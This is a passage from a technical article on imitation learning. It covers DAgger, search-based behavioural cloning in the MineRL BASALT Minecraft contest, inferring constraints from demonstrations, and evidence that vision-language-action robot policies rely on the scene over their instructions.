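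Ross and his colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. The expert was a person in the racing game Super Tux Kart and a planning program in Super Mario Bros. They report that DAgger did better than earlier methods on both games.

In the pen task, the labeller could see a stray sheep beside two cows and show the agent how to remove it, even if the original recordings never included that situation. But the labeller needs to have read the task description, because someone who doesn't know that the pen should hold only one kind of animal might label walking away as the next action.

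DAgger's guarantee depends on how much reward a mistake loses when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues bound the shortfall at roughly μT × ln|Π| / n, where μ is the largest such loss. Walking the wrong way for a moment loses little, so μ is small if all mistakes are of that kind. Pressing Escape in an empty field can make the whole task fail, and the expert can't correct that afterwards.

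Foster and colleagues also prove that, when one candidate policy matches the demonstrator, no method of this kind can beat cloning for every set of candidates. They still expect such methods to help in practice, and give an artificial two-step task in which the benefit is enormous. The demonstrator's first action follows a complicated pattern, but correcting a wrong first action is easy. A cloned agent has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can learn the correction instead. Similarly, an agent might learn to remove a stray sheep more easily than it learns the many small movements that keep one out.

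The main drawback is the amount of human work. A full-length cave episode has 3,600 frames. If a person needed two seconds to choose the right keys and mouse movement for each, one episode would take two hours. Milani and colleagues allowed each team at most ten hours of human feedback when they retrained the finalists' agents in 2022, which would cover five cave episodes at that speed. Labelling only selected frames would take less time, but someone would have to decide which frames matter. People may also find it hard to say from a still picture what they would do in the next twentieth of a second.

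### Cloning by search

UniTeam, which came second in 2022, tried to limit drift without collecting new labels. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, describe how the agent searches the recordings:

1. Before the agent plays, VPT turns every frame in a chosen set of recordings into a list of 1,024 numbers. VPT's memory of recent frames also affects the list, so two similar views can have different numbers if different things happened just before.
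2. During play, VPT does the same for the agent's current frame. A program compares this list with all the recorded ones by adding up the absolute differences between their numbers, and picks the closest.
3. The agent presses the keys that the player pressed at that moment, then the keys from the player's next step, and so on. After each step, the program measures how far the agent's new situation is from the player's.
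4. If the distance passes a threshold, the program searches again. It also searches again after 128 steps, according to Milani and colleagues, even if the two situations still match.

In one successful cave episode, the agent searched six times and followed each recording for about five seconds on average. It entered the cave after around 15 seconds.

This method also makes the agent more likely to take rare actions. Malato and colleagues point out that the agent could copy a press of the key that ends the episode even if it was recorded only once, but they didn't test this because they had disabled the key.

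In the contest, UniTeam outscored the cloning baseline by 0.99 on the cave, 0.46 on the house, 0.21 on the pen and 0.13 on the waterfall. Its lead was largest on the cave, the task that depends mainly on finding the right kind of place. We can't tell from the scores whether repeated searching was responsible, since the agent also differed from the baseline in other ways.

Malato and colleagues report that the agent, using 100 recordings, reached a cave in 40% of attempts, compared with 15%, 25% and 30% for cloned VPT models of three sizes. An appendix lists the agent's success rate with the same number of recordings as 90%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 40% figure is more believable because the team measured 43% in a later comparison.

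The team also tried other Minecraft tasks, and only the search agent killed any spiders or zombies. It killed the zombie in 50% to 60% of attempts with 10, 25 or 50 recordings, but did worse with 100. Malato and colleagues suspect that the collection had become too dense for such a simple task, though they didn't test this.

In some cave episodes, the agent faced a cave, turned away, and came back after a new search. Malato and colleagues think it may have copied players who were avoiding enemies. In the episode with six searches, the agent was killed about 30 seconds into play, roughly 15 seconds after it entered the cave. That attempt still counted as a success under the team's five-second rule.

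The choice of recordings also mattered. With one batch of 50, the agent did unusually badly at finding caves. With another 50, it did 20% better, but still worse than with the other numbers of recordings. The agent copies what the player did in the closest recording, so a poor recording can determine its next few seconds of play.

Searching again can't help if the recordings contain nothing suitable, because the program always picks the closest moment, however different it is from the agent's situation. Malato and colleagues also found that visual similarity strongly influences VPT's lists of numbers, so the search may overlook a small difference that matters for the task. If the agent has two cows and a stray sheep in its pen, the closest moment might show a pen with only two cows. The player in that recording has finished and walks away, so the agent would walk away too, leaving the sheep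 inside.

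## Conditions that a small set of demonstrations does not reveal

Any single-task policy, whether it searches the recordings or trains a network on them, can learn only from players' actions that the pen should hold one kind of animal. Most players may never have had to deal with a stray sheep in the pen, so the recordings may contain few examples of what to do about one.

### Several rules fit the same recordings

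Suppose a developer has 20 recordings of good pens, and in each one the player fenced a square beside a house and led in two cows. "At least two of the same animal" fits all 20, but so do "exactly two animals" and "only cows". Most of the pen's conditions have rivals like these:

| Condition in the description | Another rule that may fit the recordings | A recording that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
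| At least two of the same animal | Exactly two animals | A player fetches a third cow |
| Only one kind | Only cows | A player fills a pen with sheep |
| Next to a house | Near the starting point, which is in the village | A player who starts far from any house walks to one first |
| A gate that people can use easily | A gate anywhere in the fence | A player moves a gate because a wall blocks it |
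| No harm to the village | No rule at all, because harm was never useful | A player walks past a villager's cows to fetch a wild one |

The cloning loss can't distinguish between such rules, because it depends only on the probabilities π(aᵢ | sᵢ) at the recorded steps. Two policies could give every recorded action the same probability but act differently when a stray sheep wanders into the pen. One might remove the sheep, while the other shuts the gate with it inside. If no recording contains a stray, the two policies have the same loss, and adding more recordings without strays won't change that. Which policy training produces then depends on the network's design, its random starting weights and its earlier training. VPT was first trained on ordinary play, where no rule limits a pen to one kind of animal.

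### A rule that matters in one episode in fifty

Suppose the rule about strays changes what players do in 2% of episodes. (This rate is an assumption, not a measurement.) The chance that 60 recordings, roughly what KAIROS used per task, contain no instance of the rule at work is

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

In the full collection of about 2,700 pen recordings, the expected number of instances is 54. The same calculation for other rates gives:

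| Episodes in which the rule matters | Chance that 60 recordings show no instance | Expected instances in 2,700 | Recordings needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 270 | 29 |
| 2% | 30% | 54 | 149 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 13.5 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2.7 | 2,995 |

One instance is rarely enough to learn from. If a player takes two seconds to remove a stray, the 54 instances fill 2,160 of about 6.5 million frames, or 0.03%. The expected share is the same with 60 recordings. A larger collection gives the network more examples of the rule but does not increase the rule's weight in the average loss.

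Foster and colleagues' argument about whole episodes also explains why an agent might learn the gist first. A policy that never builds a pen differs from the demonstrators in every episode, so a single recording is enough to rule it out. A policy that ignores strays differs from them in only 2% of episodes, and 60 recordings fail to rule it out 30% of the time. In theory, ignoring strays loses at most 2% of the reward, unless the agent lets in more strays than the players did.

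This doesn't explain why a policy leaves out the gate. Every good recording includes one, so a policy that omits it departs from the players in every episode. A policy can miss the gate because it takes up few steps within each recording. The rule about strays has the same problem and is also absent from most recordings.

### Acts that nobody performed

Prohibitions are harder to learn than requirements. In a good recording of someone building a pen, the player neither attacks villagers nor plants flowers, but the recording doesn't show that attacking villagers is forbidden while planting flowers is merely unnecessary.

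Recordings in which nobody does a certain thing are stronger evidence of a rule against it when people would often do it if they were free to. Suppose players who had never heard of a rule against attacking villagers would attack one in 1% of episodes. The probability that 60 of their recordings in a row would contain no attack is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. An observer who initially gave the rule a 50% chance of existing should be only about 65% sure of it after watching 60 such recordings.

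Suppose that, without a rule against it, half of players would take a cow from a villager's pen because it is closer than a wild one. The chance that none of ten recordings shows a player doing this would then be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so ten such recordings are strong evidence of a rule. It takes far fewer demonstrations to reveal a ban on something tempting than a ban on something few people would want to do.

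Behavioural cloning doesn't make this inference. It lowers the probability of attacking on frames like the recorded ones, which is enough while the agent keeps seeing such frames. But in Minecraft, the same mouse button breaks blocks and hits villagers. An agent that gets stuck behind a villager may press that button, as players did when a block was in their way.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, treat learning constraints from demonstrations as a problem of missing labels. They count everything in the demonstrations as allowed, then train a policy to maximise reward. The policy's behaviour supplies unlabelled examples, some allowed and some not. A classifier must learn to distinguish the two without any confirmed violations.

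### Inferring a rule from what the demonstrator gave up

A player who walks past a villager's cows to fetch a distant wild one has passed up an easier way to fill the pen. *Constraint inference* methods look for rules that explain such choices. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) starts from a demonstration that is close to the most efficient way of doing a task. Any sufficiently more efficient route that obeys the known rules must break an unknown one, or the demonstrator would have taken it. The method generates many of these more efficient routes, divides the space into cells, and looks for a set of forbidden cells that every such route enters at least once and no demonstration enters.

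Often many sets of cells fit. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible constraints by how much more likely each makes the demonstrations. Their algorithm works like this:

1. It starts with a model of the task that has a known reward and no unknown constraints. The model gives each path ξ a probability proportional to exp R(ξ), where R(ξ) is the path's total reward, so better paths are more likely.
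2. For each candidate constraint, such as a place to avoid or a move never to make, it computes q, the share of the model's paths that would break it.
3. It rejects any candidate that a demonstration breaks, and adds the remaining one with the largest q.
4. It updates the model and repeats, until the next constraint would improve the fit by too little.

If a rule excludes paths with a total probability of q, each remaining path becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely. Suppose the model predicts that 70% of players would take a penned cow and 1% would attack a villager. If players do neither in ten recordings, a ban on taking penned cows makes those recordings about 170,000 times as likely, because (1/0.3)¹⁰ is about 170,000, but a ban on attacking villagers makes them only 1.1 times as likely.

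Scobee and Sastry's stopping rule can exclude constraints that matter only in rare conditions. They assess fit by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the predicted paths are from the observed ones. Adding a constraint lowers it by −ln(1 − q), where q is the fraction of the model's remaining paths that would break the constraint. In their main results, the algorithm stops when the improvement is 0.1 or less, so it adds only constraints that at least 9.5% of those paths would break. A constraint that 2% would break improves the fit by 0.02, so the algorithm never adds it, however many demonstrations there are. A lower threshold would allow the algorithm to add it, but Scobee and Sastry found that lower thresholds also produced more false constraints.

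In a test on 100 simulated paths across a nine-by-nine grid with several kinds of constraint, the algorithm found constraints that matched the true ones but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so few paths would have included that move even without the ban.

In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others. Scobee and Sastry estimated the reward for this test from people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so nobody had to write it by hand. A developer could try something similar with the pen by recording some players who read only "build an animal pen" and others who read the whole paragraph. Differences between the groups would be evidence of what the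 extra sentences require.

### What the methods have to assume

Without such a baseline, most of these methods need a known reward. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations. For example, a player may avoid the villager's cows because of a rule or because they prefer wild ones. This is a serious obstacle for BASALT, which has no reward function.

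The demonstrator also has to be good at the task. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) suggests that if the demonstrations are poor, its method would find a different constraint under which they look optimal. A player who takes a longer route by mistake may therefore seem to be avoiding something.

A method also needs some limit on which constraints it may propose. Scobee and Sastry point out that if any combination is possible, the best-fitting answer always forbids everything that the demonstrators didn't do. Their algorithm avoids this by adding one simple constraint at a time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a more general version that penalizes each extra constraint, but the demonstrations don't determine the size of the penalty. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion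 Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) takes a stricter approach, keeping every constraint that fits and treating a place as definitely unsafe only if all of them forbid it.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) reduces the problem by using demonstrations of several tasks that share a constraint. A kitchen robot shouldn't break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. If the person making a sandwich never goes near the sink, the sink might seem to be forbidden, but someone clearing the table will probably go there. In Minecraft, recordings of both the pen and house tasks could help in this way, because both task descriptions forbid harming the village.

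### How often agents break the inferred constraints

Later methods replace the grid with a neural network. Many of them alternate between training an agent to collect the known reward and training a classifier to separate the agent's behaviour from the demonstrator's. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) writes the second step as

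ĉ = arg max_c [J(π̂, c) − J(π_E, c)]

Here J(π, c) measures how much a policy π enters the states that c marks as forbidden, π̂ is the agent's policy, and π_E is the demonstrator's. The classifier resembles the discriminator in adversarial imitation, but it produces a constraint instead of a reward.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods on five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks. Each task had one hidden constraint, such as a boundary the robot must not cross, a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a 20-metre gap between cars. The table gives the share of 100 test runs in which the trained agent broke the constraint:

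| Method | Cheetah | Ant | Pendulum | Walker | Swimmer | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 47% | 0% | 58% | 0% | 84% | 33% | 33% |
| Adversarial | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 42% | 14% | 19% |
| Maximum entropy, after Scobee and Sastry | 40% | 0% | 73% | 19% | 88% | 31% | 41% |
| Range of possible constraints | 0% | 2% | 39% | 7% | 59% | 24% | 31% |

The last method, which Liu and colleagues proposed, did best overall, but its agents still broke the speed limit in about a quarter of runs. Agents trained with the adversarial method broke the driving constraints less often but drove much worse.

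These constraints should be easier to infer than BASALT's. Each is a limit on a single number, the reward is known, and the demonstrator is a program trained to respect the constraint. Liu and colleagues also chose limits that an agent unaware of them would tend to break, so the demonstrators regularly gave up reward to comply. Demonstrations would not provide such regular evidence of a rule about a stray sheep. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) finds that two earlier methods do relatively poorly when the constraint has a more complicated shape than a simple boundary.

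The method in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, October 2026) does better without needing examples of violations. It first trains a network on the demonstrations to predict what each action leads to, then randomly alters the demonstrator's actions and uses the network to estimate the resulting reward. If an altered sequence has a higher estimated reward than the original, the method treats it as a likely violation, for the reason Chou and colleagues gave in 2018. A higher estimate guarantees a violation only if the demonstrator is optimal and the predictions are exact, and Zhang and colleagues don't expect either condition to hold perfectly.

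In four simulated mazes, the evaluation divided the area that was both forbidden and marked as forbidden by the area that was either. The new method averaged 0.707, compared with 0.425 for the main earlier method, which also received demonstrations that might break the rules. The measurement helps every method somewhat by counting the 15% of positions with the highest scores as forbidden, so a method has to find where the forbidden area is but not how large it is.

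A planner using the inferred maps spent 4% to 9% of its time in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for the earlier method. With the true map, it spent 0% to 6% of its time there, because the controller sometimes cut corners. In one maze, IQ-Learn spent 0.1% of its time in forbidden areas but reached the goal from only 5 of 20 starting points.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method with the type of constraint specified in advance, as a limit on position. From one demonstration, it estimated the limit for a running robot as −2.98, when the true value was −3. It was less accurate for a four-legged robot with the same true limit, estimating −2.05. One recording can therefore be enough to estimate a missing number if the rest of the rule is known, but a single-task policy doesn't start with that information.

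### Recordings of players who didn't do the task

BASALT's collection labels an attempt a success whenever the player ended it by hand, so it mislabels some failures as successes and some successes as failures. Milani and colleagues found one cave recording that counts as a success even though it ended in under two seconds, probably because of an accidental key press. In several waterfall recordings, the player made the waterfall and then stared at it until time ran out. These count as failures only because the player didn't end the attempt. Another player spent a cave attempt making stone tools.

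The largest group of unusual recordings is 67 cave recordings in which the player found a cave, explored it, came out and went looking for more. The files share a name prefix, so they may come from one contractor who misunderstood when to stop. Milani and colleagues estimate that unusual recordings make up less than 1% of the collection and believe they wouldn't affect training, but still recommend removing or checking them.

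The 67 recordings could have a disproportionate effect on the policy, because the cloning loss is summed over frames and a player who doesn't stop produces many of them. In the earlier example, a player spent 40 frames in a cave before stopping, so the best policy stopped with probability 1/40 per frame. About 5,080 such players produce some 203,000 cave frames. If each of the other 67 spends a minute in caves without stopping, they add 80,000 frames. The best stop probability then falls from 1/40 to about 1/56, even though the flawed recordings are only 1.2% of the cave collection.

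A developer can easily remove these recordings because the collection lists how each episode ended. A recording of a pen with no gate is harder to find. The organisers found the outliers by sorting the recordings on various measures and looking at the extremes, but a player who forgets the gate may take a normal amount of time and click a normal number of times.

Mistakes like this are especially damaging to constraint inference. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm rejects a constraint if even one demonstration breaks it. If each player has a 1-in-1,000 chance of harming the village by accident, there is a 94% chance that 60 recordings contain no such accident, but only a 7% chance that 2,700 contain none. A larger collection could therefore make the algorithm miss the rule. Newer methods tolerate some violations, but Liu and colleagues found that agents broke the constraint significantly more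 often as the share of flawed demonstrations rose from 20% to 80%.

Flawed recordings can be useful if someone labels them. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) infer constraints from groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked, including groups that break the rules to different degrees. If a person ranks a pen with a sheep among the cows below an otherwise similar pen without one, the ranking gives direct evidence about strays that a good recording can't provide.

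### Good players who do things differently

Correct demonstrations can also produce a policy that violates a condition if players satisfy it in different ways. Suppose every player places exactly one gate, a third of them before building the fence, a third halfway through and a third at the end. A policy that can't tell whether it has already placed a gate will place one with probability 1/3 at each of these points. It will build a pen with no gate in (2/3)³, or 30%, of attempts, and one with two or more gates in 26%. More recordings with the same mix of timings wouldn't reduce these errors. If all the players had placed the gate at the end, the same policy would have placed exactly one.

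A robot policy trained to minimise squared error averages conflicting demonstrations. If half the demonstrators steer 30 degrees left around a tree and half steer 30 degrees right, the prediction with the lowest error is straight ahead. BASALT's agents avoid this by choosing from a list of actions, but they can still switch from one player's plan to another's. The house task makes such switching more likely because its instructions asked contractors to keep to the village's style but not to copy an existing house exactly. The organisers wrote that they were more interested in slight deviations.

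*Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) reports that its method can learn to respect several constraints from demonstrations that show different styles of behaviour.

Recordings from different villages, with different animals and different things going wrong, rule out mistaken explanations of what the players were doing. But when players act differently in the same situation, their next action is harder to predict. A developer might therefore vary the starting conditions widely but ask every player to place the gate last.

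### Do fine conditions improve as fast as the gist?

None of these studies varies the number of demonstrations and measures success at the main task separately from success at a condition that rarely matters. If the error for each kind of situation is inversely proportional to the number of examples of it, a condition that matters in 2% of episodes needs 50 times as many recordings as the main task to reach the same error. An agent that learned to build a pen from 60 recordings would then need 3,000 to deal with strays equally well, slightly more than BASALT has for the pen. Real learning curves may differ, and a pretrained network may need fewer examples, but the agent should still learn the rare condition more slowly than the main task.

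If every demonstration shows a detail, the agent may learn it as early as the rest of the task. The block-pushing robots that Agarwal and colleagues trained on little data had apparently learned which side to return the block to before they could push it reliably. Every demonstration of the pen task shows the gate and the second cow, so more recordings should help with them about as much as with the fence, provided the policy can determine what it has already done.

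Choosing which demonstrations to record may take less work than collecting thousands more. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need a large number of demonstrations to learn a constraint accurately, and proposes an active method, in which the learner helps choose which demonstrations to collect next. A developer who has read the description could also do this by hand, starting some players beside a pen that already contains two cows and a sheep. Ten such recordings would contain about as many examples of removing a stray as 500 ordinary ones. But the policy would still learn nothing about conditions the developer did not think to stage.

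## Robots and game agents that receive the instruction but act on the scene

A developer can't stage every situation, but can describe the conditions in text given to the policy. A language-conditioned policy could then follow a rule that its demonstrations barely show. But cloning trains the policy to use the instruction only where the words help predict the demonstrator's next action, and in many robot datasets the camera view already provides most of the information needed for that prediction.

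Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models. These contain a pretrained *vision-language model*, which splits the camera images and the instruction into tokens, small units that it processes together. In many recent models, a second network turns the result into a *chunk* of upcoming movements. The robot carries out some of the chunk, takes new pictures and repeats the process. Most of the recent tests include π0 and π0.5, which produce each chunk by refining random numbers, as Diffusion Policy does.

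Developers train these models on demonstrations that each pair one sentence with many frames. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that this imbalance pushes models toward visual shortcuts. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Vision Overrides Language* that the images also supply hundreds or thousands of tokens, while the instruction supplies a few dozen. Even so, one word can decide which way the robot goes, so how much the words matter depends on how much they add to what the view already shows.

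### What the words add to the view

Suppose a scene contains a cow and a sheep, and each recording comes with one of two instructions, "fetch the cow" or "fetch the sheep". Let v be the view, ℓ the instruction and a the demonstrator's action. The lowest average cloning loss that a policy can reach from the view alone is the entropy H(a | v), which measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows v. With the words as well, the lowest loss is H(a | v, ℓ). The difference is the *mutual information* between the action and the instruction, given the view:

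H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = I(a; ℓ | v)

This is the most that training can gain from the words. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it also measures how much the action reveals about the instruction:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The inequality holds because the remaining uncertainty, H(ℓ | a, v), can't be negative. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to explain why robots ignore instructions. If the view nearly always determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is close to zero, and a policy that ignores the words does almost as well as one that uses them.

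The table shows a policy that ignores the instruction at the moment the demonstrator sets off toward one of the animals. For the losses, the policy picks each animal as often as the demonstrators did, and for the success rates, it always picks the more common one.

| | 99 cows to 1 sheep | 50 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the instruction is "cow" | 0.010 | 0.693 |
| Loss when the instruction is "sheep" | 4.605 | 0.693 |
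| Average loss, all of which the words could remove | 0.056 | 0.693 |
| Success if tests use the same mix of instructions | 99% | 50% |
| Success if tests use each instruction equally often | 50% | 50% |

The instruction helps one-twelfth as much in the first case as in the second. An ordinary test with the same mix of data as training would also miss the problem.

The gain from the instruction comes only once per recording, because after the player sets off toward the sheep, the frames show which animal it is. For a policy that remembers everything since the start, the total gain over all steps can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction at the first frame. Even in the 50-to-50 case, that is only 0.0003 nats per step when spread over the 2,400 steps of an average pen recording. A policy with a short memory could gain more, because the instruction would remind it of what it was doing.

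The same reasoning applies to parts of an instruction. Let g be the gist, such as "build a pen", and q a qualifier, such as "with a gate". Then

I(a; g, q | v) = I(a; g | v) + I(a; q | v, g)

and the last term is at most H(q | v, g). If every instruction to build a pen also mentions a gate, the last term is zero, however many other tasks the dataset contains. The policy can learn to build a gate from the demonstrations, but it has no reason to connect the gate with the word. For the word to matter in training, some recordings would have to show people building pens without gates when the instruction left the gate out.

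Rewording the instruction doesn't help much either. Phrasing a request for a cow in ten ways makes the exact sentence harder to guess from the view but no more useful for predicting the action.

The bound limits how much a policy can gain from using the words, but it doesn't prove that a network will ignore them. At 99 to 1, the best policy still uses them. If the view always determines the instruction, a policy that uses the words and one that doesn't can have exactly the same loss. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* for the logarithmic loss and for the squared-error loss that trains π0 and π0.5. They add that networks tend to learn the simplest cue that works, which favours the policy that doesn't use the words. More demonstrations of the same kind don't make the two losses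 differ.

### Robots trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues tested the idea by training the same kind of model with and without the instruction. They used 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark and the four task sets of LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks.

| | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
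| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The RoboCasa gap is small enough to be partly chance, since with 1,200 attempts behind each figure, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. The LIBERO results fit the bound well. In the first three sets, each scene appears with essentially one task. In Goal, ten tasks share a scene, and a policy that can't tell them apart should succeed about one time in ten.

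This experiment shows that a model could do most of these tasks without the words, but not that the model trained with them ignored them. In another test, Lian and colleagues trained on two large sets of real recordings and got a loss of 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these losses comparable, but the first is more than 60% higher. In simulated versions of such scenes, the model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary model succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, so the words probably made a real difference there.

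Fang and colleagues took models trained with instructions and removed the instruction only at test time. On the LIBERO benchmark, average success fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. Models trained on the same benchmark therefore rely on the instruction to very different degrees. Some of the drop may come from the blank instruction itself, which never appeared in training.

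### New instructions in familiar scenes

Keeping the scene and changing the instruction is more informative. Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, gives the robot a different feasible task in LIBERO's scenes, such as picking up an object that was previously only background. They recorded whether the gripper touched the named object, whether the robot completed the new task, and whether it completed the scene's original task instead.

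| | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

The last column is the strongest evidence, because a robot that had never learned to grasp the new task's object might fail at that task, but this wouldn't explain why it so often completed the old one. When Fang and colleagues removed the old task's object from one set of scenes, average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%. So the robots could already do some of the new tasks but failed at them when the familiar object was present.

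Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, instead kept the instruction and changed the image. They trained a small model on short movements with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". With the matching image, the predicted movement went in the instructed direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% with no image and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Guessing would give 50%, so the conflicting image often outweighed the words.

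### Reaching for the place where an object used to be

The title of *Seeing Is Not Reaching: Instruction Shortcuts Override Visual Grounding in Vision-Language-Action Models* sounds like it describes the opposite problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five LIBERO tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they gave a new instruction in a familiar scene. In another, they kept the instruction and swapped the requested object with a different one.

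When the instruction changed, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went where they had always gone for the scene's original task. The other three, all from the π family, responded to the new instruction, but mostly by going where the requested object had been in training. If the object had moved, they usually closed the gripper on whatever was there instead.

The same inequality explains this with the roles reversed. If x is an object's position, it adds at most H(x | ℓ) of information about the action once the instruction is known. If the soup was always in the same spot during training, a policy could learn to map "soup" to that location without finding the soup in the image. Both shortcuts are forms of causal confusion, and they arise because scene, instruction and location always occurred together in the recordings.

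Zhang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5. The instruction can influence the model's actions by reaching the action part directly or through the image tokens, which can take in the words and pass on where the named object is. The researchers blocked each route in 200 attempts with moved objects.

| | Attempts that reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
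| Direct route blocked | 64 |

Blocking the direct route made almost no difference when every object was in its usual place, and the robot still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts. So π0.5 can find a moved object to some extent, but the direct route steers it toward the old location. The paper's title describes π0.5 well, but not π0, which reached none of the moved objects with either route blocked, or the three models that followed the scene.

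Failure rates also depend on what the testers change. π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. On LIBERO-Plus, another benchmark of altered LIBERO scenes, it succeeded in 85.8% of attempts after layout changes. On LIBERO-PRO, the benchmark with the swapped objects, it succeeded in 31.7%.

### Instructions that change partway through

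Li and colleagues changed the instruction while the robot was moving. They first told π0.5 to put a can of alphabet soup in a basket, then told it to fetch the salad dressing instead. When the change came after 8 control steps, the robot followed the new instruction in 7 of 10 attempts. When it came after 16 steps, the robot followed the new instruction only once and delivered the soup in 7 attempts.

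On a pair of tasks with two identical bowls, π0 and π0.5 followed all 80 changes to the instruction made at the start but only 2 of 80 made 15 steps later, well before the gripper had closed on anything. By then, the arm's position already showed which bowl the robot was heading for, and in every training recording the robot had headed for the correct bowl.

The robots still followed new instructions when the scene did not yet indicate what to do. In LIBERO's Goal set, when the new instruction kept the object and changed only its destination, π0.5 followed all 48 changes made in the first 40 steps. When the new instruction named a different object, π0.5 followed 12 of 48 changes at step 20 and 1 of 48 at step 60.

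In one attempt, the robot had stopped following the instruction, but the part of the network that produces actions still gave the instruction's tokens 92% as much weight, or "attention", as it had at the start. High attention to the instruction is therefore poor evidence that it affects the robot's actions.

The team's remedy moves the arm to a position from which the robot has previously completed the new task, then runs the unchanged policy from there. For π0.5, this raised success after late instruction changes from 1.2% to 93.1%. Returning the arm to its starting pose achieved 90.0%. Both remedies get the robot to do the new task without making the policy more responsive to the instruction.

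An agent that has started building a pen could have the same problem with a condition that comes late. If the same steps always followed a half-built fence in training, the agent could continue with those steps regardless of the instruction about the gate.

### The right object and the wrong detail

Some robots ignore the instruction altogether and carry out the old task, but one that picks up the wrong cup when told to pick up "the cup on the left" may have followed the noun and missed the qualifier. Fang and colleagues tested this with three identical cups on a real table. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations for the middle cup and one each for the others. Grasping the left or right cup required no new skill, but when asked for them, the robot touched the correct cup in only 20% and 30% of attempts, respectively.

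The most detailed results come from Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFollow*. Its simulated tasks are meant to require the agent to use the instruction to know which task to do. There are 75 tasks but only six kinds of starting scene, four of which have 16 tasks each. Given the scene, the uncertainty about the task is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for LIBERO, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Nearly all of LIBERO's uncertainty comes from its Goal set, which has ten equally common tasks and makes up a quarter of the data, so it contributes ¼ × log₂ 10, or 0.83 bits.

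Guo and colleagues trained nine policies on 50 demonstrations per task. They then tested the trained instructions, the same instructions with objects moved, new combinations of familiar words, and both changes together. These are the completion rates for π0.5, which had the best average:

| What the instruction specifies | As trained | Objects moved | New combination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
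| Which object, by position ("to the left of") | 98.8% | 42.5% | 58.1% | 40.1% |
| Which object, by colour, size or shape, and what to do with it | 100.0% | 68.8% | 20.6% | 16.7% |
| The route and the object's final orientation | 81.3% | 53.8% | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| Order, "not", and "if … then" | 79.6% | 33.3% | 30.0% | 20.8% |

π0.5 averaged 47.3% across the whole table with the real instruction and 5.2% with a blank one, so it was using the words. The first column also shows that cloning can teach a robot to follow qualifiers, including routes and conditions, if it can't infer them from the scene alone.

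On new combinations of routes and orientations, no policy completed more than 2% of tasks. But Guo and colleagues also scored whether a policy chose the correct object, waypoint or orientation at each stage, and seven of the nine policies scored between 29% and 34%. These seven probably got the same early stage right, such as picking up the named object, and then missed the rest, but the combined score doesn't show which stage failed.

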